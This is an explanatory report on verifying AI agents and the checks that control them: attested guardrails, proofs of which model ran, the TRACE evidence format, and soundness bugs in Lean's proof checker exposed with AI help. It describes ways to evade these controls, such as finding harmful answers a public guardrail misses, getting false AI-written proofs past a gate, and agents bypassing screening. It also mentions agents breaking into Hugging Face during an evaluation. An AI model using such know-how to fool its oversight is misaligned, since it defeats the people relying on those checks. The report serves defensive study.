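The design splits the software into two parts. The guardrail and its wrapper are public, and the TEE measures them when it loads them. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent as secret data and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. Users can therefore confirm which guardrail ran without learning anything about the agent.

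They built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and chat on services such as Telegram, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. Inside the TEE, the agent can reach a language model only through a local program that applies the guardrail. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, runs outside the TEE.

Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials that changed a line of the guardrail, all 100 that changed a byte of the attestation, and all 100 that changed the agent's answer. Hashes and signatures make this result almost certain, so the tests mainly rule out gross programming errors.

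The TEE made the system slower, by 34 percent on average:

| Task | Without the TEE | With the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 screens for unsafe content | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| The agent writes an answer in that test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds |
| Loki checks the facts in an answer | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds |
| The agent writes an answer in that test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds |

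Producing the attestation took another tenth of a second, and a user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. Response times varied widely between runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour (about $138 a month), compared with about 1 cent ($7.50 a month) for a small ordinary one, because the whole system has to fit in the TEE's memory. A business could easily afford that, but a hobbyist might not.

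In one version of the design, the agent requests the attestation itself, and the signed document covers the answer but not the question. A developer could therefore obtain an attested "Yes, that is safe" in reply to a harmless question and present it as the answer to a different one. Signing the question too prevents this. If the user also adds a random number to the question, the developer can't reuse an old reply to the same question.

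If the private agent can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE, it may also be able to bypass the guardrail's screening without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's private part to text, such as prompts. The public wrapper must then have no faults that the agent's tool calls could exploit.

The language models, including Llama Guard 3, which makes the safety judgement, run on services outside the protected area. The attestation shows that the wrapper was built to request a verdict from Llama Guard 3, but not that the service used this model to answer. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

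### Combining several kinds of evidence

An agent that depends on outside services needs evidence about each of them. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) provide a framework for this in *VET Your Agent*. They assume that the host, whoever runs the agent's machine, is malicious and may swap the model, alter inputs or invent outputs. They cite reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

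In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists its components and the kind of proof a verifier should demand for each. For the purchasing agent, it might list a language model, a supplier register and the program that connects them. A trace records the agent's steps, including each tool call and its result. The verifier checks the proofs for an output against the identity document, without having to trust the host.

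The proof can be a TEE attestation or a cryptographic proof of the calculation. For services the agent reaches over the web, Grigor and colleagues favour a third kind, the Web Proof. A secure web connection assures the host that it is talking to the model provider, but the provider doesn't normally sign its replies, so the host could show the bank an invented one. In a typical Web Proof, a third party called a notary takes part in the connection and vouches for the transcript. The host can reveal the model's reply while hiding its own password for the service. The bank must trust the notary not to conspire with the host.

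The overhead of Web Proofs was typically less than three times a direct call. It grows with the length of the transcript, so using a larger model doesn't increase it. For public information such as prices, a small program in a TEE can make the request and attest to the reply with less overhead. Grigor and colleagues combined both methods in a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision.

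A host could run the trading agent several times, publish the decision it likes and suppress the others. The published decision would still be genuine and would pass verification. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim only to authenticate the outputs that people see, and leave full independence from the host for future work.

They also assume that every outside service behaves as it should. A Web Proof can show that a reply came from the model provider's server, but the provider could have used a cheaper model than the one it sold.

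### Did the stated model write the text?

A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, storing the weights with fewer digits, or dropping part of a long document. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers can't detect such changes from the text if the provider makes them rarely enough. A purchasing agent running on a cheaper model might misread more invoices. An outsider could ask the provider to run the model in a TEE, have an auditor recompute some of the replies, or demand a cryptographic proof of the calculation.

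#### Running the model in a TEE

The measured software can hash the weights as it loads them and include that hash in the signed document, along with the hash of the reply. Any change to the weights then changes the hash in the document. The TEE must cover both the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation.

How much confidential computing slows a system depends heavily on the equipment and how well engineers configure it. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without protection on one machine with NVIDIA's B200 chips. A well-configured system lost 1 to 3 percent of its throughput, and standard software with its usual settings lost 30 to 40 percent. Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay for each operation that involves the main processor, which matters less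 when the system handles many requests together. Another part comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be reassuring.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses on the older H100 of 17.7 percent for one model and 21.1 percent for another. The H100 also protects less. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both as well.

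The outsider has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Anyone who stole an attestation key could forge the whole statement. Song adds that the method ties providers to particular GPUs and excludes chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

#### Recomputing a sample

An auditor with a copy of the model could run it on the same input and compare the results. But honest runs may differ because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100 each time, but adding 0.4 to 0.4 first and then adding 100 gives 101. A GPU may add the numbers in a different order when it handles a different batch of requests. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word may then change too.

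*DiFR* (2025) uses a statistical test to check which model a provider ran. A trusted copy of the model scores each token, a word or piece of a word, that the provider returned. The auditor combines the scores of many tokens to judge whether the provider's output differs from the trusted copy's because of ordinary rounding or because of a different model, precision or setting. Loosening the test's tolerance reduces the risk of flagging an honest provider, but the test may then miss a slightly degraded model.

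The alternative is to eliminate the differences between runs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes engineering controls that make a GPU produce exactly the same result whenever the model, hardware type, prompt, random seed and settings are the same. If two results then differ by even one bit, one of the runs departed from the specification. This makes the comparison much simpler, but the auditor has to reproduce the provider's setup closely.

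The auditor doesn't have to recompute everything. Suppose the provider uses a cheaper model for a fraction f of its replies, and the auditor picks n replies at random. The chance that at least one of them came from the cheaper model is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the provider cheats on 1 percent of replies, a sample of 300 includes at least one of those replies about 95 percent of the time. The auditor still has to recognise it, and the provider mustn't know in advance which replies the auditor will choose. For a service that sends a million replies, 300 checks require roughly 0.03 percent more computation.

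This makes recomputation attractive for openly available models. Song objects that customers of a closed model don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the random seed. An independent auditor could hold them, but the provider would have to trust the auditor with its weights, and customers would have to trust it with their conversations.

A client can also check an output without rerunning the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider publishes a hash that fixes all the intermediate values of the calculation, then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network for the client to check. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. zkLLM, an older system that proves the full calculation, took 388 seconds to produce its proof.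 The newer method gives weaker assurance, because one path covers only a small part of the network and a provider that altered little of it could often pass.

#### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof can cover every step of a model's computation without requiring the verifier to repeat it. These proofs work on integers, so researchers first convert the model to integer arithmetic. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for three open models with about 30 billion parameters each. The proof establishes that the integer model with the committed weights produced exactly the given text, and it also covers the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

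One GPU took 92.5 seconds to produce the proof for 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B. The proof cost 6.4 cents at public GPU rates. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. This might well be acceptable for an agent that reads an invoice and moves 1,800 euros, if the supplier can wait a minute and a half, but it would be far too expensive for every reply from a popular chatbot.

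The proof is also large, at about 135 megabytes, and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. The effect on usefulness seems smaller than that difference, because the integer versions of the two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But the company must use the integer version to get a proof, so its tests of the original model don't fully apply to it.

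Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it proves results for a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a proof of about 19 megabytes per request. But by default, a proof checks only one token, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

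Song objects to both approaches because providers don't normally run the integer model. His design leaves the normal model unchanged. The provider commits to a record of the calculation and then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error.

The number of pieces to sample depends on how much cheating the customer will tolerate. Suppose half of the calculation is bad, so each sampled piece has an even chance of missing the bad half. A hash of the provider's commitment selects the pieces, so a dishonest provider could keep making new commitments until it got a lucky selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. With 105 pieces, the chance is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The design samples 105 items from each of three groups, or 315 in all.

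This tiny probability applies only to cheating above the threshold. At the default setting, a provider could take 49 percent of the tokens in every reply from a substitute model and still pass. Song acknowledges that such mixing falls outside the guarantee. The provider would have to keep both models loaded, but could avoid up to half the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The system is also at an early stage. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, even in an easier setting with 153 samples.

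| Method | Reported cost | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TEE | 1 to 3 percent of throughput on a well-configured B200, 18 to 21 percent on an H100 | The chip maker, its keys and the hardware's defences |
| Recomputed sample | About one extra run for each reply in the sample | An auditor with the weights and the conversations, and the tolerance or exact setup |
| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 times the original calculation for Sable | The cryptography and the verification program |

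For a closed model, a TEE is currently the only one of these methods cheap enough to cover every reply. Recomputing a sample of replies is probably better for an open model, because any customer can hire an auditor who doesn't depend on the chip maker. Cryptographic proofs make the most sense for a few valuable decisions between parties who trust neither the hardware nor each other's auditors.

All three methods identify a model by a hash of its weights or a similar commitment. A customer who cares about safety tests also needs to know that the testers examined those same weights. Jin and colleagues point to "attestable audits", which link the model a user talks to to one that provably passed an audit.

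### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

A shared format for attestations would save a bank that deals with hundreds of companies from having to learn a different one for each. TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open specification for a signed record of how an AI agent ran. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that the company OPAQUE had contributed it. OPAQUE developed the format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the foundation will provide neutral governance.

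The documentation for TRACE (2026) includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. TRACE takes much of the record's structure from existing standards. The whole record uses the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format for signed claims about a device or program, and the roles come from the attestation architecture of Birkholz and colleagues.

| Part of the record | Content in the example | Existing standard |
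|---|---|---|
| Agent | The name of the payments program | SPIFFE, for naming running software |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | AIBOM, an inventory of an AI system's components |
| Environment | Type of TEE and measurement | EAT |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, and whether the system enforces them | Added by TRACE |
| Data | The label "confidential" | Added by TRACE |
| Tools | Number of calls and a hash of their transcript | MCP and A2A, protocols for agents' calls |
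| Build | The tool that built the software, and a hash | SLSA, for records of how software was built |
| Assessment | A verifier's verdict | EAR, for attestation results |
| Public log | A link to an entry that nobody should be able to remove | SCITT, for public logs of signed statements |

One signature covers all of these parts, but they don't all rest on the same evidence. The TEE measures the software. Someone has to label the data "confidential", and the signature can't show that the label is right. The example also includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. A company that calls such a model over the internet never sees the weights, so it would have to get the hash from Anthropic and trust it, or obtain an attestation from the server that ran the model. An auditor can use the hash of the tool calls to detect a changed transcript, but only if the company has kept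 the transcript.

A TRACE record can prove which calls passed through the monitored interface, but not that the agent made no others. This qualifies the claim by Aaron Fulkerson, chief executive of the developer OPAQUE, that people can control what agents may do and "prove what they actually did" (OPAQUE, 2026).

OPAQUE argues that written policies and settings don't prove which controls remained in force, and cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The argument is correct, and signed records might have helped investigators. OPAQUE also says that the testers had deliberately reduced some safeguards. A TRACE record would have accurately shown the reduced safeguards, but it would not have stopped the attack unless a gate had blocked the agents from continuing without stronger ones.

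Chip makers' backing matters because the records are useful only if their hardware can produce the evidence. AMD and Intel sell that hardware, and OPAQUE sells services built on it, so all three would gain if customers began to demand such records. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which suggests interest, but automated systems often download software repeatedly, and the figure doesn't show how many companies use TRACE. The June documentation still describes version 0.1 as a preview that may change in incompatible ways.

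The plans for developing it further are also less settled than they first appeared. The first announcement assigned the technical work to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the group from their statements.

Other companies sell similar records. In her talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison described certificates from her company, EQTY Lab, that record the data, code and hardware behind an AI result. She put the computing overhead at 10 percent but gave no supporting measurements.

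### Valid evidence for a bad answer

Jin and colleagues also measured how often the guardrails they tested were right. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 41 percent of what it flagged was safe. Loki caught 81 percent of the false answers. An unsafe answer that the guardrail misses gets the same valid attestation as a safe one.

A dishonest developer can look for such errors deliberately. The guardrail has to be public so that users can compute its measurement, which means the developer can study a private copy and search for harmful answers that it lets through. The developer can then deliver those answers while running the genuine guardrail. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice while presenting a valid proof. They warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

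They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers and testers consider the best available, which would exclude any that a developer designed to be useless. This would make deception harder, but a determined developer could also download the best guardrail and look for its weaknesses.

Better evidence about the model wouldn't show whether the information it received was true, either. Song's guarantee doesn't cover the truth of information from outside tools. If the purchasing agent reads a fraudster's invoice, Sable could prove that the stated model recommended paying it, and a TRACE record could show that the approved policy was in force. The bank would know how the payment order came about, but to find out whether the company owed the money, someone would still have to ask the warehouse whether the goods had arrived.

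## Can the program that does the checking be wrong or be tricked?

The bank's evidence that an approved checker passed the payment is worth little if the checker makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to verify that their rule module has no bugs, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* assumes that its proof checker accepts only true statements. Such expectations have their best-documented test in proof checkers, which are small and written by experts who study each other's code. In 2026, people also began using AI models to search proof checkers for faults. When a gate accepts proofs from an untrusted AI, nothing else would catch an error in the proof checker.

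### What a proof of False means

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing formal proofs and checking them by computer. Slides from Lean (2026) list Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft among its industrial users. Lean's developers call its official proof checker the kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

In Lean, False is a statement that should have no proof. A checker that accepts a proof of False has a soundness bug of the worst kind, because every other statement then follows. Suppose a faulty checker in the travel example has accepted that 5 is at least 7. It also accepts, correctly, that 5 is not at least 7. The agent can then argue as follows:

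1. 5 is at least 7.
2. Therefore, either 5 is at least 7 or the unknown address belongs to the consulate. (An "either-or" statement is true if one of its parts is true.)
3. 5 is not at least 7.
4. Therefore, the unknown address belongs to the consulate.

Steps 2 and 4 use standard rules of logic, and any other claim could replace the one about the address. A single bug in an obscure part of the checker could therefore let the agent prove every obligation the Airlock sets and send the passport anywhere.

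In March 2026, Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False, using tips from experts. The model found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and none in Lean's official checker. The experiment doesn't show that Lean was safer, because the model received unequal tips for the two systems. People found several soundness bugs in Lean that summer.

### How to check a proof from someone you don't trust

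Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors try to exploit the system. Lean classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is the right assumption for a gate that has to control an untrusted agent. Its guidance from before the summer recommends a series of increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it does | What can still get past it |
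|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Show that the official checker accepted the proof | Gaps in earlier theorems that the proof uses |
| List of axioms | Shows which statements the proof takes for granted | Programs that add a theorem without having it checked |
| lean4checker | Runs the saved proof through the official checker again | Saved files that an attacker has deliberately corrupted |
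| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, then checks it outside with the official checker | Bugs in the official checker or the sandbox |

A Lean proof can include programs that run while Lean builds it, and a malicious program could tamper with the machine. Building the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, guards against this. The tool comparator, described in Lean's guidance as the "gold standard", exports the finished proof from the sandbox as plain data. It also checks that the proof establishes the theorem the user asked for, by comparing the proof's theorem statement with a copy the user wrote.

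### The Lean bugs of July and August 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the official checker accept a proof of False, but only if the program ran in the same process as the checker. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, which keeps untrusted programs separate from the checker.

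Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture in nearly a century. Kumar's proof had no visible gaps, and Lean accepted it.

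On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the supposed disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project, wrote an account of the incident, and skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces long passages from it.

A proof checker has to confirm that every object in a proof is of the right type, such as a number where the rules call for a number. The error was that Lean's official checker did not check one part of a complicated kind of definition. The part of Lean that people normally use to enter definitions does check it, so an ordinary user would never have noticed the fault. However, a program could trigger the fault by sending the definition straight to the checker. De Moura describes this as a bug in the checker, not in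 the logic it implements.

#### Why comparator and a second checker accepted the proof

The tool comparator did not help because it runs the exported proof through the same official checker. The sandbox confines malicious programs, but the exported data alone was enough to exploit the bug. Lean (2026) confirmed in the release notes for the fix that the bug could be exploited even against people who used comparator.

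Users can set comparator to run a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. This option is off in Lean's sample configuration. Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, so turning the option on would not have protected someone with a slightly old copy.

According to de Moura, nanoda performed the check that the official checker lacked, but it had an unrelated bug that left a name elsewhere in the proof unverified. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix had come out a week before the report about Lean. The part of Kumar's proof that the official checker never inspected contained something that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted.

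Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. Either possibility is worrying, because the model either used a public bug report, which could also help an attacker target anyone who hasn't yet updated, or found a combination of two unrelated bugs without that help.

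A vulnerability entry from Rapid7 attributes both missing checks to Lean's official checker, but de Moura attributes one of them to nanoda. If Rapid7 is right, the two checkers shared a weakness, and nanoda was less of a safeguard than it seemed. Lean's developers later added a check on the same kind of name to the official checker, but they described it as extra hardening, not a fix for a soundness bug.

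The search for similar faults soon found more. The notes for Lean's 10 August release (Lean, 2026) list fixes for five soundness problems, including the two from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five affected users of comparator who relied only on the official checker.

These bugs do not cast much doubt on mathematics formalised in Lean, because exploiting them seems to take deliberate effort. A later version of the official checker still accepts Lean's main mathematical library, which suggests that none of its theorems depended on the bugs. The bugs matter much more for a gate like the Airlock, because its proofs come from an agent that may try to do something the contract forbids, and a single false proof could be enough to get that action approved.

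### Faults outside the proof checker

A correct proof about a program does not cover the other software the program needs. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a program that compresses and decompresses files, and proved important parts of it correct in Lean. They proved, for example, that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with Anthropic's Claude. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't find out the code was verified and give up. Claude then fuzzed the program, running it on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it failed. After more than 105 million runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code, but two faults elsewhere.

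The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. When a program requested an enormous amount of memory, the calculated size could exceed the largest number the machine can hold and start again near zero. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes, and the program wrote far more. Attackers can often exploit such an error to take control of a program. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

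The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's header. The header of a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip crashed when it tried to reserve that much space. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The theorem about compressing and decompressing would not have helped, because it covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker can send any file.

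The post compares this with CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Tests published in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in the unverified code that read the input. The verified code held up well in both cases, so verification seems worth the effort. But a company that advertises a verified checker should state which parts its proofs cover.

#### When the proof and the running program disagree

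Another fault was in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the company's engineers found it while using GPT-5.6 to experiment with code review. Lean uses a logical definition of the function when reasoning about it and faster compiled code when running it. When the starting position was far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the entire original.

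Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code, because some calculations would otherwise take too long. In one case, engineers proved by ordinary reasoning that a piece of extracted text was empty, and by running the compiled code that it was not. Any statement can be derived from a contradiction, so they used this one to derive Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor displayed the tick marks it uses for accepted proofs.

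The official checker had not made an error here. It recorded the proof's assumption that the compiled result was correct, and a user who inspected the list of axioms could see that the proof relied on more than Lean's three standard ones. Comparator's sample configuration permits only those three. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report, and the two forms of the function agreed five days after the report.

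A person might have noticed that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was suspiciously short. But Trail of Bits says that Anthropic's genuine formalisation has 13 million lines, which nobody could realistically read. With proofs that long, users depend almost entirely on the checker and the settings they chose for it.

### Thompson's compiler argument

Even a checker whose source code is perfect could be harmful once someone compiles it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. The compiler is itself a program, and developers usually build a new version of it with the previous one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of this:

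1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever the compiler translates the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could still notice this.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, then restores the original source code.
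4. From then on, the harmless source code produces a harmful compiler, because the old compiler puts both changes back in every time.

The same trick would work on a checker. A compromised compiler could recognise the source code of the purchasing company's checker and add an instruction to the compiled program to approve every payment to a certain account. The bank could read the source code and find nothing wrong. It could rebuild the checker and compare measurements, as in remote attestation, but if it used the same compiler, it would get the same harmful program and the measurements would match.

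David A. Wheeler developed an answer, which he called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler, preferably from a different developer. Suppose the suspect compiler is A, its published source code is S, and the second compiler is T:

1. Use T to compile S. The result, B, is a version of A that T has built.
2. Use B to compile S. The result is C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B and A contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A faithfully implements S, both do what S prescribes, so they should translate the same source code into exactly the same file. C and A should then be identical. If A contains Thompson's trick and T doesn't, neither B nor C will contain it, and the comparison will show a difference.

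The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, and A must have been produced by compiling S with A itself. T can be slow and have faults, as long as it compiles S correctly and doesn't contain a matching trick. A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but someone still has to read that code to see whether it is harmless. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, so it is practical for real software.

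### Which defences work?

#### A smaller checker

Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse applies to proof checkers too. HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has a core of about 500 lines. The rest of the system can produce a theorem only by calling this core to apply one of a few basic rules, so a bug elsewhere can't create a false theorem. Lean's official checker does more of the work itself, including processing the complicated definitions involved in the Collatz case. Moving that work out of the checker would reduce the code users have to trust, but it could make proofs longer and checking slower.

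A small core can still have soundness bugs. Lawrence Paulson, a co-creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledged in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that another could turn up at any time. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), testing often misses these bugs because they usually involve errors the developer didn't think of and so didn't test for.

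#### A separate process

Isolating the checker from any programs contained in the proof would have prevented three of the five soundness problems in the August release. This takes little effort and blocks the crudest attacks, so any gate that accepts proofs from an AI should do it. However, it can't stop an attack that works through the proof itself.

#### Several independent checkers

De Moura argues that the Collatz case supports using independent checkers, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. A current version of nanoda would have rejected it. According to the Lean slides, a disagreement between two checkers also reveals a bug that neither would have caught alone. This is a strong argument for running a second checker, but it doesn't show that two checkers make a false proof practically impossible.

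If two checkers each missed one random error in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would miss about one in a million. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose errors at random but looks for a bug in each checker and a proof that exploits both. A second checker adds the work of finding another bug, which may be modest for an AI model that can search day and night.

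Sometimes a single proof can't exploit the bugs in both checkers, for example when the first accepts a false proof only if it contains something that the second always rejects. In July, however, the nature of a bug in Lean made it possible for one proof to exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in an external checker, according to Lean's developers.

Checkers may also share bugs. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the same fault as the official checker in July because he had adapted the relevant part from it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". A company that ran both checkers on the Collatz proof would therefore not have had two independent checks.

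The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of proof checkers for Lean. It had five checkers in February 2026, according to Breitner (2026), and a later round lists 36, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The organisers run each checker on 97 invalid proofs. The official checker, nanoda and lean4lean now reject all of them, but nine others accept at least one. Six of those nine accept the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, some of the six appear to be variants of one another, so there are probably fewer than six independent failures.

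A perfect score shows that a checker handles the tricks people have already thought of. Developers can also download most of the tests and fix their checkers until they pass. The Arena is therefore good at preventing old bugs from returning, but it is weaker evidence that no new ones exist.

If a gate requires several checkers to agree, it will refuse a valid proof whenever any one of them rejects it by mistake. In the Arena, lean4lean rejects 7 of 150 valid proofs. Checking time is less of a problem. The official checker takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Lean's main mathematical library, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest checker takes about one. The proofs for a hotel booking would be far shorter.

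Using checkers written in different languages also gives some protection against Thompson's attack. A backdoor in Lean's compiler could affect lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean, but not nanoda, which is built with a Rust compiler.

#### A verified checker

Because lean4lean is written in Lean, people can use Lean to prove that it follows the rules of Lean's logic. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports progress towards such a proof and describes a checker that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one. A complete proof would address the kind of bug behind the Collatz case, in which the program departed from a sound logic. Lean4lean had this bug too, which shows that people can work on verifying a checker for years before the proofs cover all of it.

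The approach is also somewhat circular, because a proof checker has to check the proof about the proof checker. Having an independent checker examine that proof too would help, but the proof would still assume that the compiler and the runtime work, and Claude found a serious fault in Lean's runtime over a weekend. A sealed gate that accepts proofs from an AI should probably combine a separate process with at least two checkers that share no code, and reject any proof on which the checkers disagree.

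### What carries over to rule engines

The purchasing agent's rule engine performs a simpler task than Lean's checker. It receives an amount, a supplier number and an order number, and makes a few comparisons. An attacker who can send only three short values has far fewer ways to trick a checker than one who can send definitions and proofs of any length. This is a good reason to restrict what the agent can submit to the checker.

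Errors in a rule engine also tend to stay local. If the comparison with the supplier register has a bug, the 2,000-euro limit still works. In a proof checker, however, one bad step can make every statement provable.

The program that reads the request and puts it into standard form is in the same position as lean-zip's archive reader. If a company verifies the comparisons but not the code that turns "7.800" into a number, an attacker will concentrate on that code. The company should also decide in advance that a crash in the checker blocks the payment, because if a crash let the payment through, the agent would have a reason to cause one.

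A disagreement like the one between Lean's two versions of a text function could also occur in policy languages such as Cedar, where a solver analyses a translation of the policy but a separate engine enforces it. If the translation and the engine treat an unusual supplier name differently, the solver could correctly report that the translation allows no forbidden payment while the engine lets one through. Engineers can look for such differences by running millions of requests through both and investigating every case where the results differ.

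The company could run two rule engines from different developers and pay only if both approve. This would catch a bug that only one engine has, but both would still approve a bad payment if they used the same mistaken rule or the same faulty program to interpret the invoice. The engines therefore also need to get their rules and invoice data independently. Learned checkers, such as language models that judge requests, can be misled too, often just by persuasive text in the request.

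The danger from bugs in the verification tools depends on who writes the proof. When engineers use Lean or a similar tool to verify their own rule engine, they have no reason to search for a proof of False, and they seem very unlikely to trigger the July and August bugs by accident. If they have an AI write the proofs and never read them, they should take the same precautions as with a stranger's proof.

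Finally, the one-hour fix helped only the people who installed it. The week-old nanoda was already out of date, and a checker inside a car or a chip could easily stay out of date for years. Someone must be able to replace a faulty checker quickly, so its designers can't make it unchangeable, however carefully they verified the first version.

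## Can the hardware and software beneath the checker be compromised?

Even a flawless checker runs on an operating system, firmware and chips that may have faults. Some of these components are much harder to replace than the checker.

### Integrity at loading and integrity while running

Secure boot and attestation deal with load-time integrity, which means that the machine loaded an approved program. An attacker can still violate runtime integrity by taking over a correctly signed program after it loads, so that it no longer does what its code prescribes.

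Suppose the purchasing company's checker reserves space in memory for a 100-character supplier name and stores the 2,000-euro limit next to it. If the checker doesn't test the name's length, a longer name overwrites the limit, and a fraudster could raise it to 9,000 euros by putting such a name on an invoice. The checker's file on disk hasn't changed, so its signature and measurement are still correct.

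An intruder can also change the limit by exploiting a flaw in the operating system's kernel, which can normally write to any program's memory. This works even if the checker itself has no flaws. A TEE is meant to keep the kernel out of the checker's memory, but it doesn't stop the attack that uses an overlong name, because that attack exploits a mistake in the checker.

Memory can even change without a faulty instruction. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers used such flips on an NVIDIA GPU to alter the tables that control access to its memory. They could then write to memory on both the GPU and the main processor, tamper with AI models and steal cryptographic keys. A hash of the model's weights taken at loading would not detect this. The researchers carried out the full attack, with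 real bit flips, on only one GPU and simulated the flips on others, so it is unclear how many machines are at risk.

One possible remedy is control-flow attestation, which records the path a running program takes through its code so that a verifier can look for paths that should be impossible. *WarpGuard* (2026) works towards this for programs that run partly on a GPU. It would probably miss the altered limit, because a checker that compares 7,800 euros with a limit of 9,000 follows the normal path for an approved payment.

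### What a verified kernel proves

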